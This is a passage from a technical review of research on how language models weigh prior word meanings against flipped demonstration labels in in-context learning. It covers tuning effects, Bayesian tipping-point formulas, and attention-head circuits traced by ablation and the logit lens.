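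The result for the smallest model is less clear. Its accuracy with correct labels fell by about five points on these six tasks, and by 7.3 points on the full set of eleven that the researchers used elsewhere. They suggest that it may have overfitted and started to treat even meaningful labels as arbitrary. If so, it could still recognize a complaint while relying less on the word "complaint", but its scores can't rule out some loss of knowledge.

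Correct-label accuracy is also an imperfect test of knowledge, because a symbol-tuned model learns better from demonstrations, which could hide a loss of knowledge. Testing without demonstrations avoids this problem. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects, no model lost more than 1.7 points after symbol tuning when tested this way. A broad loss of knowledge is therefore unlikely, although MMLU doesn't test the six tasks directly.

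The best evidence comes from a further experiment in which the researchers trained separate copies of the models on only one kind of symbol. These are the results for Flan-PaLM-62B. The first two columns are averages over eleven tasks, and the last is over the six with two labels.

| Symbols used in training | Correct labels | Neutral labels | Flipped labels followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 50.5% | 23.8% |
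| Numbers | 70.4% | 52.7% | 30.7% |
| Letter combinations | 70.1% | 59.4% | 33.5% |
| Words | 73.4% | 60.7% | 54.2% |

The copy trained on words followed flipped labels 21 points more often than the copy trained on letter combinations. The two had similar scores with correct labels and with neutral ones, so they were about equally good at the tasks and at learning new labels. The likely reason for the difference is that letter combinations have little meaning to ignore. A model trained on "lantern" and "gravel" also has to learn to disregard what a word normally means, and it probably does the same with "complaint" when the labels are flipped.

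Neutral labels are therefore only a partial control. They measure whether a model can learn a new mapping, but not how much weight it gives to the meaning of a familiar word. Two models with the same knowledge and the same neutral-label score can still differ a lot in how strongly they resist flipped labels.

### A newer model before and after tuning

In a more recent comparison, Krishna Kumar tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. On the short film reviews of SST-2, the two were almost equally accurate without demonstrations (90.5% for base, 90.4% for tuned) and with eight correct ones. With eight flipped demonstrations, though, the tuned model gave the natural answer ten percentage points more often. Tuning seems to have increased the model's resistance to flipped labels without changing how well it could judge the reviews.

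But the ten-point gap isn't very stable. With two flipped demonstrations, the base model resisted more, and with four, the two models were about two points apart. Over all eight of Krishna Kumar's tasks, both models averaged between 79% and 80% with eight correct labels. With flipped or rotated labels, the base model averaged 47.2% and the tuned model 52.8%. This difference is in the same direction as the PaLM result but fairly small.

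The tuned model was more accurate than the base model under flipped labels on six of the eight tasks, with the largest gap, 19 points, on hate speech. But on that task it was also more accurate without demonstrations, at 66.4% against 40.5% for the base model. Its extra resistance to flipped labels there may therefore partly reflect better judgement, or at least a better understanding of the question.

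On MRPC, a paraphrase task, the tuned model was about ten points less accurate than the base model under flipped labels. This may reflect trouble using the demonstrations more than a weak prior, because the tuned model was also less accurate with correct demonstrations than with none. Krishna Kumar's prompts also begin with an ordinary instruction, so a tuned model might resist flipped labels partly because it is better at following that instruction.

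### Preference training and reasoning training

Chat models usually go through preference training as well, which makes answers that people prefer more likely. No published flipped-label test seems to isolate its effect, but several recent studies of finished chat models have examined related behaviour.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compared base and tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on tasks where the prompt has to override the model's usual expectations. In one task, the model predicts how a particular person will answer a survey question from that person's earlier answers. Across these tasks, the tuned models were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. On ordinary tests of ability, they were more accurate in eight of 24 comparisons and less accurate in two. The researchers suggest that possible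 explanations include unusually strong priors and too much training on questions with a single right answer.

The prompt's format could also have caused such a drop. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that tuned models were worse at using information from the prompt with the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, than without it. Sorensen and colleagues tried a plain format and two chat formats on each tuned model and kept the best result, so formatting probably doesn't explain their finding.

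How the prompt presents the conflicting information matters too. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave three pairs of small base and tuned models false statements, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. The base models went along with a single-sentence statement 65 to 87% of the time, and the tuned models only 22 to 37%. When a longer passage supported the same claim, the figures rose to at least 98% for the base models and 88% for the tuned ones. The tuned models had the same stored facts in both cases, so their resistance to the short version doesn't mean that they held those facts firmly. Flipped demonstrations resemble the short version because they give no reason for the unusual labels.

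In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested preference training directly, although they used instructions instead of demonstrations. They trained models towards one side of everyday value conflicts, such as individual choice against the needs of a group. As training went on, the models increasingly gave the trained answer even when told to answer from the other side. This happened with ordinary fine-tuning and with two common forms of preference training. In both forms of preference training, the effect was stronger when the model was allowed to move further from its starting point.

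The models also became worse at recognising which of two answers expressed the other side's values. This need not mean they had lost that knowledge, because a question counted as recognised only if the model identified the right answer for both sides. A model that always picked the trained answer would score zero even if it understood both. After a small amount of training on recognition questions, a Llama model went from near zero to over 90% on new questions, both at recognising the other side's answers and at answering as that side would. This suggests that much of the knowledge was still there, although Dierking and colleagues caution that the two kinds of question had similar wording.

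There is less evidence on reasoning training. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that reasoning models sometimes replace an unusual condition in a problem with a more familiar one, even though they can follow the instruction. This suggests they might resist flipped labels, but a puzzle with one odd condition is quite different from a series of consistent examples.

### Comparing resistance between models

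Resistance to flipped labels is a poor way to compare what different models know. Under flipped labels, Flan-PaLM-62B gave the natural answer to as many as 76% of questions before symbol tuning and at most 43% afterwards. Its accuracy with correct labels rose slightly, so the drop doesn't indicate a loss of knowledge. Comparisons between models of different sizes have the same problem if their training also differed.

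Comparing questions within one model is safer because the model's training is the same for all of them, but tuning can still affect some tasks more than others, as it did in the Llama pair. A better test would also use the same labels for every question, for example by marking many statements "true" or "false" and checking which markings the model resists most. Differences in resistance would then depend less on how training had changed the model's response to particular label words.

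## How many flipped examples overturn a prior, and why would size matter?

One common explanation of in-context learning is that the model does something close to Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Before any demonstrations, the model assigns some probability to each rule that might connect reviews to labels. Each demonstration then raises the probability of the rules that fit it and lowers the probability of the others.

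Suppose a model's training has made the natural rule 50 times as probable as the flipped one, and each flipped demonstration is three times as likely under the flipped rule as under the natural one. Three demonstrations multiply the odds of the flipped rule by 27, so the natural rule is still more probable. A fourth raises the factor to 81, which makes the flipped rule more probable. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The prior contributes −3.9 to the log-odds of the flipped rule, each demonstration adds 1.1, and the flipped rule is more probable once the total passes zero.

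If this is right, it seems researchers could measure the strength of a prior by counting the flipped demonstrations needed to overturn it. But the count also depends on how much the model learns from each demonstration.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that predicts how a model's answers change as examples accumulate. The formula has separate terms for the prior probability of each rule, how well each rule predicts an example, and how efficiently the model learns. With only two rules, the log-odds in the formula rise in a straight line, as in the example above. Real models usually learn less from later examples than from earlier ones, so a realistic formula must also account for this.

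### The tipping point

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues include diminishing returns in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Applied to flipped labels, their formula is:

log-odds of the flipped rule = b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of flipped demonstrations, and b is the prior, which is negative when the model initially favours the natural rule. γ is the strength of each demonstration, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns diminish. When α is 0, every demonstration counts equally. When α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so doubling the evidence takes four times as many demonstrations.

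The two rules are equally probable when the log-odds are zero. Solving for N gives the tipping point:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Here are three imaginary models, all with α = 0.5.

| Model | Prior (b) | Force of each demonstration (γ) | Tipping point (N*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | −6 | 1 | 36 |
| 3 | −6 | 2 | 9 |

Model 3 has a stronger prior than model 1, but fewer flipped examples overturn it because model 3 learns twice as much from each one. Someone who only counted the flipped examples needed would wrongly conclude that model 1 had the stronger prior.

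The length of the prompt can determine which model looks more resistant. After one flipped demonstration, the flipped rule has a probability of about 2% in model 3 and 5% in model 1. After four, it's 12% in both. After 16, it's 88% in model 3 and 50% in model 1. Two studies could therefore rank the same models in opposite orders because one used two demonstrations and the other used 16. It's better to test several lengths, because the curve's starting point depends on b and its steepness on γ.

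The tipping point is also extremely sensitive to α. For model 2, it would rise from 36 to 7,776 if α were 0.8, and to about 60 million if α were 0.9, in which case the model would never flip in practice.

### Separating the prior from the demonstrations

If the effects of the prior and the demonstrations simply add, researchers can separate them without fitting a curve. Let B be the prior's contribution to the margin in favour of the natural answer, and D the contribution of correctly labelled demonstrations. Flipping the labels reverses the demonstrations' effect, so the margin is B + D with correct labels and B − D with flipped ones. Half the sum of the two margins is then B, and half the difference is D.

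In the film-review example near the start, the margin was 2.2 without demonstrations and 0.7 after four flipped ones, so D was 1.5. Four correct demonstrations should then give a margin of 3.7, and the average of 3.7 and 0.7 is 2.2, the margin without demonstrations.

Asking the question without demonstrations would be a simpler way to measure B, but it would remove the permitted labels and the layout, which help the model answer. The half-sum uses two prompts that both include them and differ only in which label goes with which example. Neutral labels provide a check on D. The model has no prior for them, so its margin for the right neutral label should be about 1.5. If it isn't, the influences don't simply add.

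The calculation overstates B if demonstrations shift the margin more when they agree with the prior. For example, if the correct labels added 2 to the margin and the flipped ones subtracted only 1, half the sum of the two margins would be B + 0.5.

It also assumes that the whole prior survives once the model has read the demonstrations, which may not be true. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, compared models' answer probabilities before and after showing them a proposed answer, for example from a calculator. An ideal Bayesian would keep its full prior margin and add the new evidence. On arithmetic problems, the nine models they measured kept only 20 to 65% of that margin. If demonstrations have the same effect, the half-sum would give a value between about 0.4 and 1.4 for a prior margin of 2.2.

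If that shrinkage is the same for every question, it doesn't change how the questions rank within one model. Comparisons between models are much less reliable, because Kawada and Kellis found that the share depended on the combination of model and subject, and that a model's size did not determine it.

The share might also fall as the prompt gets longer. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that Llama models rely less on word frequency later in a passage, and that larger models tend to rely on it less. Leaning towards common words is quite different from leaning towards the ordinary meaning of "positive", but if both tendencies fade in the same way, the half-sum would underestimate B more with each added demonstration.

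Another complication is that B combines what the model has learned about the labels with how it judges the particular review. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability that a review is praise. Its margin can't go beyond 2.2 in either direction, however sure it becomes of the labelling rule. With many demonstrations, the margin would approach 2.2 under correct labels and −2.2 under flipped ones, so half the sum would approach zero even though the model's judgement of the review hadn't changed.

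The half-sum therefore works best with few demonstrations, before the margins level off. With many, half the difference is more informative. In this example it approaches 2.2, the strength of the model's leaning towards reading the review as praise. So even when a model follows the flip completely, researchers can still recover its original reading of a review if they compare its answers under both sets of labels.

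### How well does the formula fit?

Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula mainly on personas. They gave a model up to 128 demonstrations with answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist or a psychopath, and then asked whether it would say a given statement. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probability of an answer that fitted the persona followed an S-shaped curve. With more demonstrations, it rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off near its maximum.

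They also used activation steering to change the model's leaning without changing the prompt. They averaged the model's activations for answers that fitted the persona, subtracted the average for answers that didn't, and added the result to the activations in one layer as the model ran. Steering towards the persona shifted the whole curve to the left, so the model needed fewer demonstrations, and steering away from it shifted the curve to the right. The formula predicts this if steering changes b but not γ.

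The fitted formula predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. Its predicted tipping points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones.

The researchers then tried flipped labels on sentences from financial news, rotating "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The correlation was 0.96. The flip took more demonstrations than a persona did, which under the formula could mean either that the prior was stronger or that each demonstration had less force. We can't tell which from the count alone.

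The steering result is better evidence for the formula than the close fit is, because many formulas can produce an S-shaped curve, but steering also moved the curve in the way a change in b should. However, very strong steering pushed the answers towards chance instead of further towards the persona, and steering had no clear effect in some other models, such as Phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over 100 random prompts at each length, and an average can rise smoothly even if the answers to individual prompts change suddenly.

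A good fit doesn't show that a model is doing Bayesian updating. Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian formula with three that don't assume it. On seven instruction-tuned models, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, and the others had between 0.160 and 0.168. The Bayesian formula was best at predicting a whole learning curve from its first 5%, but they reported this only for small models trained on artificial data. They concluded that their results are compatible with Bayesian updating but don't prove it. It seems safest to treat b and γ as descriptions of behaviour.

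The prior may also depend on how complicated a rule is. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B long lists of words produced by random walks around two networks, a ring and a grid. The grid has more connections and takes 96 bits to describe, against 64 for the ring. When they fitted a version of the formula, b was lower for the grid, meaning the model needed more evidence to adopt it. A flipped rule might also need more evidence, because it is the ordinary rule plus a reversal. Some of the resistance to flipped labels would then reflect a preference for simpler rules and have little to do with film reviews.

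Kowalyshyn and colleagues suggest that the model was both inferring the structure of the networks and copying recent patterns. The formula describes the inference but not the copying, so its predictions could fail, particularly when the order of the examples matters.

### Priors that persist

Under the formula, a prior never disappears, but enough evidence can outweigh it. The model should eventually become almost as sure of the flipped labels as it is of the correct ones.

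Kossen and colleagues found that models' certainty about flipped labels levelled off below what they reached with correct ones, even in the longest prompts the models could take. Instructions explaining that the labels were flipped helped at first but stopped helping as demonstrations accumulated. The researchers concluded that demonstrations cannot remove the prior's effect.

The plateau may not be permanent, because very slow learning would look the same in a prompt of limited length. If α is 0.9, going from 100 to 200 demonstrations raises the log-odds by only 0.11γ, which would be hard to see on a graph. Newer models that accept longer prompts might get past the plateau.

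Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026) cites *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) for the view that prompts with very many demonstrations can overcome a model's biases. Bigelow and colleagues took their flipped financial-news task from the same 2024 paper, but they chose their main tasks so that models would come close to 100% within 128 demonstrations. The formula's success on those tasks is therefore little evidence about priors that take more demonstrations to overcome.

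### When the order of the examples matters

The formula counts demonstrations but ignores their order. Kossen and colleagues tested whether order matters by changing the labelling rule partway through a prompt. Some prompts began with correct labels and switched to flipped ones, others did the reverse, and others alternated. When a prompt contained equal numbers of both, the order should have made no difference according to the formula, but the models' predictions favoured the more recent rule.

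The order of the examples matters much more when an experiment flips only some of the labels than when it flips all of them. If every label is flipped, the most recent examples support the same rule as the earlier ones. But two prompts with half their labels flipped could produce quite different answers depending on whether the flipped examples came first or last.

Liu found a much larger effect of order, using identical labels instead of flipped ones. After eight demonstrations, the model had to decide whether a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" fits a dog or a cat. When seven demonstrations were labelled "cat" and one "dog", Qwen3-8B got 42% of the dog descriptions right. When all eight were labelled "cat", it got none right.

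A smooth curve wouldn't predict so large a change from one more example. But that example also made the rule "always answer cat" fit all eight demonstrations, which it couldn't do while one was still labelled "dog". A Bayesian learner that considered this rule might also change its answers abruptly, so the drop to zero is evidence against the simple formula but not against Bayesian updating in general.

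Another of Liu's results is harder to explain that way. When the last demonstration before the question was a correctly labelled dog, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. The same demonstration had no effect when it came first. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner should give that example the same weight in either position.

A flipped-label test normally includes both labels, so a model is unlikely to get stuck on one answer in quite this way. A prompt that ends with several identical labels could still distort the result. Researchers can reduce this risk by using equal numbers of each label and averaging over many random orders. They should also use the same orders for the correct and flipped prompts, or the half-sum will reflect differences in order as well as labels.

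### Does a belief have a fixed strength?

Counting flipped examples assumes that a belief has a definite strength, which a certain amount of contrary evidence can overcome. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea with coin tosses. It distinguishes a belief's content, which is what the model predicts now, from its weight, which is how many new observations the belief is worth.

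Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 should both put the chance of heads at 50%. After one more head, a Bayesian who started with no preference would move to 60% in the first case but only to 51% in the second. The second estimate is more firmly held, but this shows only when new evidence arrives.

The researchers gave nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters either a full record of the tosses or just the number of heads and tails. They then added new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. A record and a summary of the same 64 tosses contain the same evidence about the coin, so both should count as 64 observations. The record counted as between 20 and 53, depending on the model and the question, and the summary as between 9 and 151. The largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest.

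Even for one model, the weight could depend on how the researchers asked for the estimate. For Qwen3.5-397B, a summary of 64 tosses was worth nine observations when they asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, but 25 when they asked for the chance of heads on the next toss.

These differences remained when the record and the summary produced almost the same estimate. In four of the six models that Li and colleagues tested this way, 16 new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In the fifth model, the tosses moved it 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary, and in the sixth, the shift was similar after both.

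If the same is true of flipped labels, no single number of flips measures how strongly a model believes something. The number needed to overturn a belief would depend on the prompt and the question as well as the belief itself. Researchers could still compare beliefs by keeping the format and wording the same, but a belief that takes 20 flips to overturn in one format might not take 20 in another.

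The evidence for this is indirect, because the models got their beliefs about the coin from the prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't keep a count of the evidence behind such a belief, but recomputes the belief's weight from the text each time. A prior about what "positive" means comes from training, so the evidence behind it isn't in the prompt. The strength of that prior might be steadier, or it might vary in other ways.

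The study's closest test of a belief with no supporting text used steering, which changed a model's activations at a few positions so that the model gave the answer a different record would have produced. In two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses largely erased the change, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, the change lasted about as well as a belief based on a real record. Two beliefs can therefore produce the same answer but differ in how well they survive contrary evidence, even when neither has supporting text.

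The weights became much more consistent when models reasoned before answering. Three models wrote down the counts, added the new tosses and answered from the total. The same 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 observations in either form. A reasoning model might therefore give more orderly results in a flipped-label test, but those results would partly measure how well it keeps a written tally.

### Why would size matter?

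Larger models follow flipped labels more readily if γ grows faster with size than the prior b does, as Gao and Gao saw in four Qwen models. Bigelow and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B took on personas after only a few examples, while smaller models often needed more. This could be due to a larger γ or to a weaker prior against the personas.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* reports a similar pattern. Larger models in the Qwen3-VL family gained more from extra demonstrations, although these had correct labels rather than flipped ones.

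In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) argue instead that a small model has room only for the most important features of its input, such as whether a review contains words of praise. A large model also uses features that matter less. In a short prompt with some wrong labels, those extra features will match the wrong labels by chance, and the large model's predictions will follow those chance matches.

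They prove a version of this for two very simple models. The first learns to predict a number from a list of numbers. It has a single attention layer, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its prompt. The model's size, r, is the number of independent directions in the data it can use. The best small model uses the r directions in which the inputs vary most, and a larger one adds the directions with the next most variation.

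If the small model already covers everything relevant to the task, making it larger only does harm. With M demonstrations, increasing the size from r to r′ adds an error of about:

(r′ − r)/M × (signal + label noise)

Here the signal is the variance of the correct answers, and the label noise is the variance of random errors in the labels. With 16 demonstrations and ten unnecessary directions, the extra error is about 0.63 times the sum of these variances, and it shrinks with more demonstrations. If the task depends on directions that the small model lacks, the larger model may do better despite the noise.

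The second model classifies inputs by whether two hidden features match. Its size is the number of attention heads, which are units that each pick out a different pattern. The result is similar, with larger models letting in more noise from irrelevant features.

Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on five classification tasks, using 16 demonstrations and flipping an increasing share of the labels. The larger models' scores fell further, in both base and chat versions. In another test, they added an irrelevant sentence to film reviews. Llama 2 70B attended to both the review and the added sentence, while the 13-billion-parameter version attended mainly to the review. This result fits the theory, but the test compared only two models, and a model may attend to a sentence without using it to choose an answer.

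The theory's main weakness is that it covers random errors, whereas a complete flip is a consistent rule. When every label is flipped, neither of the simple models behaves like a real language model, whatever its size. In the first, the prediction is proportional to the labels in the prompt, so reversing them all exactly reverses the answer, and there is no prior to overcome. In the second, positive and negative matches cancel so that reversing all the labels leaves the answer unchanged, which means no number of flips could overturn the prior.

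The theory is more useful for prompts where only some labels are wrong. It may also help explain why γ grows with size, since a model that uses more features can learn more from the same demonstrations, including things that aren't true.

The two explanations predict different scores on a fully flipped prompt. Large models' scores should fall towards chance if the models are only more sensitive to noise, but well below chance if they learn more from each demonstration and so adopt the flipped rule. The best InstructGPT model in Wei and colleagues' experiment scored 22.5%, which noise alone can't explain, so the account in b and γ fits that result better.

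## What happens inside a model that reads flipped labels?

In the account in b and γ, the prior and the demonstrations pull a model's answer in opposite directions, and researchers have begun to trace both influences inside models. A transformer processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which updates the activations at every token. The residual stream is the running total of these updates at each token. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. To find out what a part does, researchers often use ablation, in which they remove the part or replace its output with an uninformative one and see how the answers change.

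### Reading an answer halfway through

A model normally produces its answer from the residual stream after the last layer. The logit lens gets an answer from an earlier layer by skipping all the layers after it:

scores at layer ℓ = W × LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at the last token of the prompt after layer ℓ, LayerNorm rescales it, and W is the matrix that the model normally uses after its last layer to score every token in its vocabulary. Unlike a truth probe, the logit lens needs no training. It is also a stricter test, because the answer has to be in a form that the model's output step can use.

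Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to 11 models on 14 classification datasets. Correct and flipped demonstrations gave similar accuracy in the early layers, then diverged at a "critical layer". In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy tended to rise with correct labels and fall with flipped ones, so stopping early would have made the model more accurate when the labels were flipped.

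The table shows GPT-J's average accuracy when the researchers removed different parts after layer 16.

| Parts removed after layer 16 | Correct labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| MLPs | 65.8% | 38.0% |
| Attention heads | 64.5% | 47.6% |
| Whole layers | 64.0% | 47.7% |

Removing the late attention heads helped almost as much as removing the whole layers, while removing the MLPs made little difference. This fits the idea that the harm comes from information copied from the demonstrations, since only attention heads can copy it.

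The gain was much smaller in the other two models in this comparison. Under flipped labels, removing late layers raised accuracy from 42.0% to 44.6% in GPT-2 XL and from 45.2% to 46.1% in GPT-NeoX, with a standard error of about 1.5 points on each figure. GPT-J is therefore an unusually strong case, although Llama 2 7B was also more accurate after 19 layers than after its final layer on every dataset.

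The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. They scored each head on how much more it attended to labels that followed inputs of the same class as the question than to other labels. They picked the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J using a toy task of sorting words into animals, sports and vegetables. Ablating these five, about 1% of the model's heads, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and flipped labels by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets. Accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. More than half the gap remained, so other parts of the model must also carry information from the flipped labels.

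### Does the model know the answer early, or read the labels late?

The divergence between correct and flipped prompts doesn't by itself show that a model "knows" the right answer and then gives the wrong one. If GPT-J can't use the demonstration labels until layer 14, both kinds of prompt will give similar results in earlier layers, even on questions it can't answer.

A control with neutral labels helps to separate the two explanations. Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with A and B in a film-review task. Under flipped labels, the early layers scored above chance with the ordinary words but not with the letters. Only the demonstrations show which letter means praise, so the early layers had probably not used the demonstrations yet. If so, their above-chance accuracy with the ordinary words must have come from the prior.

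Both explanations are therefore partly right, because the natural answer is available early and the model reads the demonstrations late. But "knows" is too strong a word. The early answer appears before the demonstrations have had much effect, so it doesn't show that the model still favours that answer after taking them into account. A plain question with no demonstrations would probably reveal the same prior.

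The early answer is also less definite than the accuracy figures suggest. With two labels, the researchers counted an answer as right if the true label was more probable than its median across the dataset. This corrects for a general bias towards one label, but a model that prefers "positive" for every review can still score well if it gives "positive" a higher probability for positive reviews than for negative ones. Without the correction, accuracy in the early layers was much noisier and sometimes no better than the baseline.

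The effect also depended on the prompt format. Of 15 formats for the same film reviews, ten produced the rise and fall in accuracy, four didn't, and one worked badly with any labels. Stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even with correct demonstrations, so some of the benefit is unrelated to false labels.

### How a model looks up a label

Gao and Gao traced in much more detail how Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B use demonstration labels. In their main experiments, they ran two prompts that differed in one place, copied some activations from one run into the other, and measured how much the margin changed. They worked out most of the mechanism with neutral labels so that the prior would not affect the results.

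An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies the values of the tokens whose keys match best. The models use this to turn the demonstrations into a kind of lookup table. With the flipped film reviews from the start, it would work like this:

1. In the middle layers, about 20 heads copy the class of each review into the label that follows it. The label after "A warm, funny film with a lovely ending" now has a key that stands for praise and a value that stands for "negative".
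2. At the end of the prompt, other heads register that "I left the cinema grinning" is praise.
3. In the upper layers, about 90 "reader" heads compare this with the stored keys. They find the labels that followed praise and copy their value, "negative".
4. About two dozen "brake" heads push against whichever label appeared last.
5. The final layers turn the result into probabilities.

The evidence that keys and values do different jobs is quite strong. When the researchers swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the values at eight of Qwen's readers accounted for 2.16 of the drop in the margin, while the keys at those readers raised the margin slightly. When the researchers instead replaced one sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, the keys accounted for 0.55 of the drop and the values for none. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class barely changed the answer.

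No single reader mattered much, but ablating 20 of them together lowered the margin by 0.74, while ablating 20 random heads had almost no effect. Ablating the brakes raised the margin by 1.39 and left the model biased towards the most recent label. If the brakes don't fully cancel this bias in the intact model, that could be one reason why Kossen and colleagues found that recent demonstrations have more influence.

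In this process, the model only has to recognise praise and look up the label that followed praise before; it doesn't have to form the answer "positive" and reverse it. But it can do this only for distinctions it already represents. For example, the models never learned to label words by their third letter, however many demonstrations they saw, and this distinction could not be read from their activations at the end of the prompt. On another such task, telling odd from even, accuracy rose from 50% to 71% when Gao and Gao wrote the missing class into the activations by hand.

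### When a model doesn't read the labels

The readers don't always look at the labels. A head has to divide all its attention among the tokens in the prompt, and when it has nothing useful to copy, it puts most of its attention on the first token, known as the attention sink. The share that goes to the matching labels is:

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + k + e^S)

Here n is the number of matching labels, L is how well each one matches, S is the score of the sink, and k covers everything else. In Qwen, heads in the early layers detect whether any label has appeared twice. If one has, a signal that Gao and Gao call the gate lowers S relative to L, so the readers attend more to the labels.

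With one demonstration per class, the model found the right neutral label only about 20% of the time, compared with 60 to 80% with two and 96% with six. A flipped-label prompt with one example of each label might therefore produce strong resistance simply because the model is hardly using the labels. This would matter less for Llama, which depends much less on repeated labels. When no label repeated, Llama still gave one of the labels on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen.

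The formula fits prompts of one length well but overestimates the attention that matching labels get in longer prompts. One Qwen reader gave six matching labels 18% of its attention in total, and nine matching labels 19%. The extra labels mostly took attention from the other matching labels, which could help explain why later demonstrations add less than earlier ones.

### Where the meaning of the words comes in

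To study flipped labels directly, Gao and Gao wrote prompts about four natural distinctions, such as animals versus food, with 12 demonstrations each. They labelled the same prompts with neutral labels, with the ordinary words, and with the ordinary words swapped. They then used the half-sum calculation to split the margins under correct and flipped labels into a part that follows the demonstrations and a part that follows the meaning of the words. The two parts were about equal in all three models, at 2.7 to 2.9 for the demonstrations and 2.2 to 2.7 for the meaning.

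The lookup circuit carries the demonstrations' part. To test this, the researchers first had to add more heads to the circuit, 110 in Qwen, because many heads that barely matter for "foo" help to copy a word like "animal". They then let only the circuit's heads work normally at the end of the prompt, and replaced every other head's output there with its output from a different prompt. With the expanded circuit of 189 heads, Qwen lost only 0.16 of the demonstrations' part, out of 2.87. With a random set of 189 heads, it lost all of it.

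These extra heads also make neutral labels a less exact control. In Qwen3-4B, the margin with neutral labels was about 1.6, while the demonstrations contributed 2.87 to the margin with ordinary words, so the two influences don't simply add. The same demonstrations seem to have a stronger effect when their labels are familiar words, so a neutral-label score can underestimate what a model has learned from flipped labels.

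Gao and Gao conclude that the part that follows word meaning lies outside the circuit, but the evidence is weaker. Removing the MLPs in all but the late layers reduced the margin by 3.8 with ordinary words and by 1.1 with neutral labels, which they take as a sign that the meaning comes through the MLPs. However, the margin with ordinary words was about three times as large to begin with, so the proportional loss was similar.

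Results for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B suggest that the two parts overlap. Keeping only the 189 heads left the meaning part intact, while keeping a random set of heads instead removed most of it (5.98 out of 6.75). Both parts probably depend on the heads that bring the class of the new sentence to the end of the prompt. The natural and flipped answers would then both rely on the same classification of a review as praise, and differ only in how the model turns praise into a label.

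### Size and instruction tuning from the inside

The same measurements in the four Qwen3 base models show how much each influence grew with model size. In the table, a positive flipped-label margin means the model favoured the flipped answer.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with correct labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with flipped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
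| Part that follows the demonstrations | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Part that follows word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Heads' suppression of word meaning | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

The part that follows word meaning grew 2.6 times from the smallest model to the largest, and the part that follows the demonstrations grew 3.6 times. The flipped-label margin rises modestly among models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's margin could easily be zero.

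The smallest model already had readers, brakes and a working gate, so following flipped labels doesn't seem to require a component that only large models have. Instead, the existing components change in strength.

Gao and Gao attribute part of the effect to heads that suppress word meaning. The last row of the table adds up how much the meaning part grew when they removed each of these heads separately. This total rises with the flipped-label margin, but so does almost everything else in the table. Relative to the meaning part, suppression was greatest in the smallest model. Larger models also have more heads to add up, so these totals don't show that suppression drives the effect of size.

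In Qwen3-4B, instruction tuning instead raised the demonstrations' part from 2.87 to 7.30 and the meaning part from 2.52 to 6.75, so both grew about 2.5 times. This mostly changed how confidently the model answered, and it still leaned slightly towards the flipped answer. In Flan-PaLM, tuning clearly increased resistance to flipped labels. The Qwen result shows that tuning doesn't always do this, although it comes from a single pair of models and four fairly easy distinctions.

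This account covers only models of up to 8 billion parameters classifying short sentences into two classes. The mechanism could be quite different when a model has to judge whether a long argument is sound.

### Recognising the task and learning the mapping

To answer a labelled prompt, a model has to recognise that the next word should be "positive" or "negative" rather than, say, "the", and it has to choose between the two. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate attention heads for these jobs in six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Task-recognition heads are those whose output points most strongly towards the permitted labels as a group, and task-learning heads are those that most favour the right label over the others.

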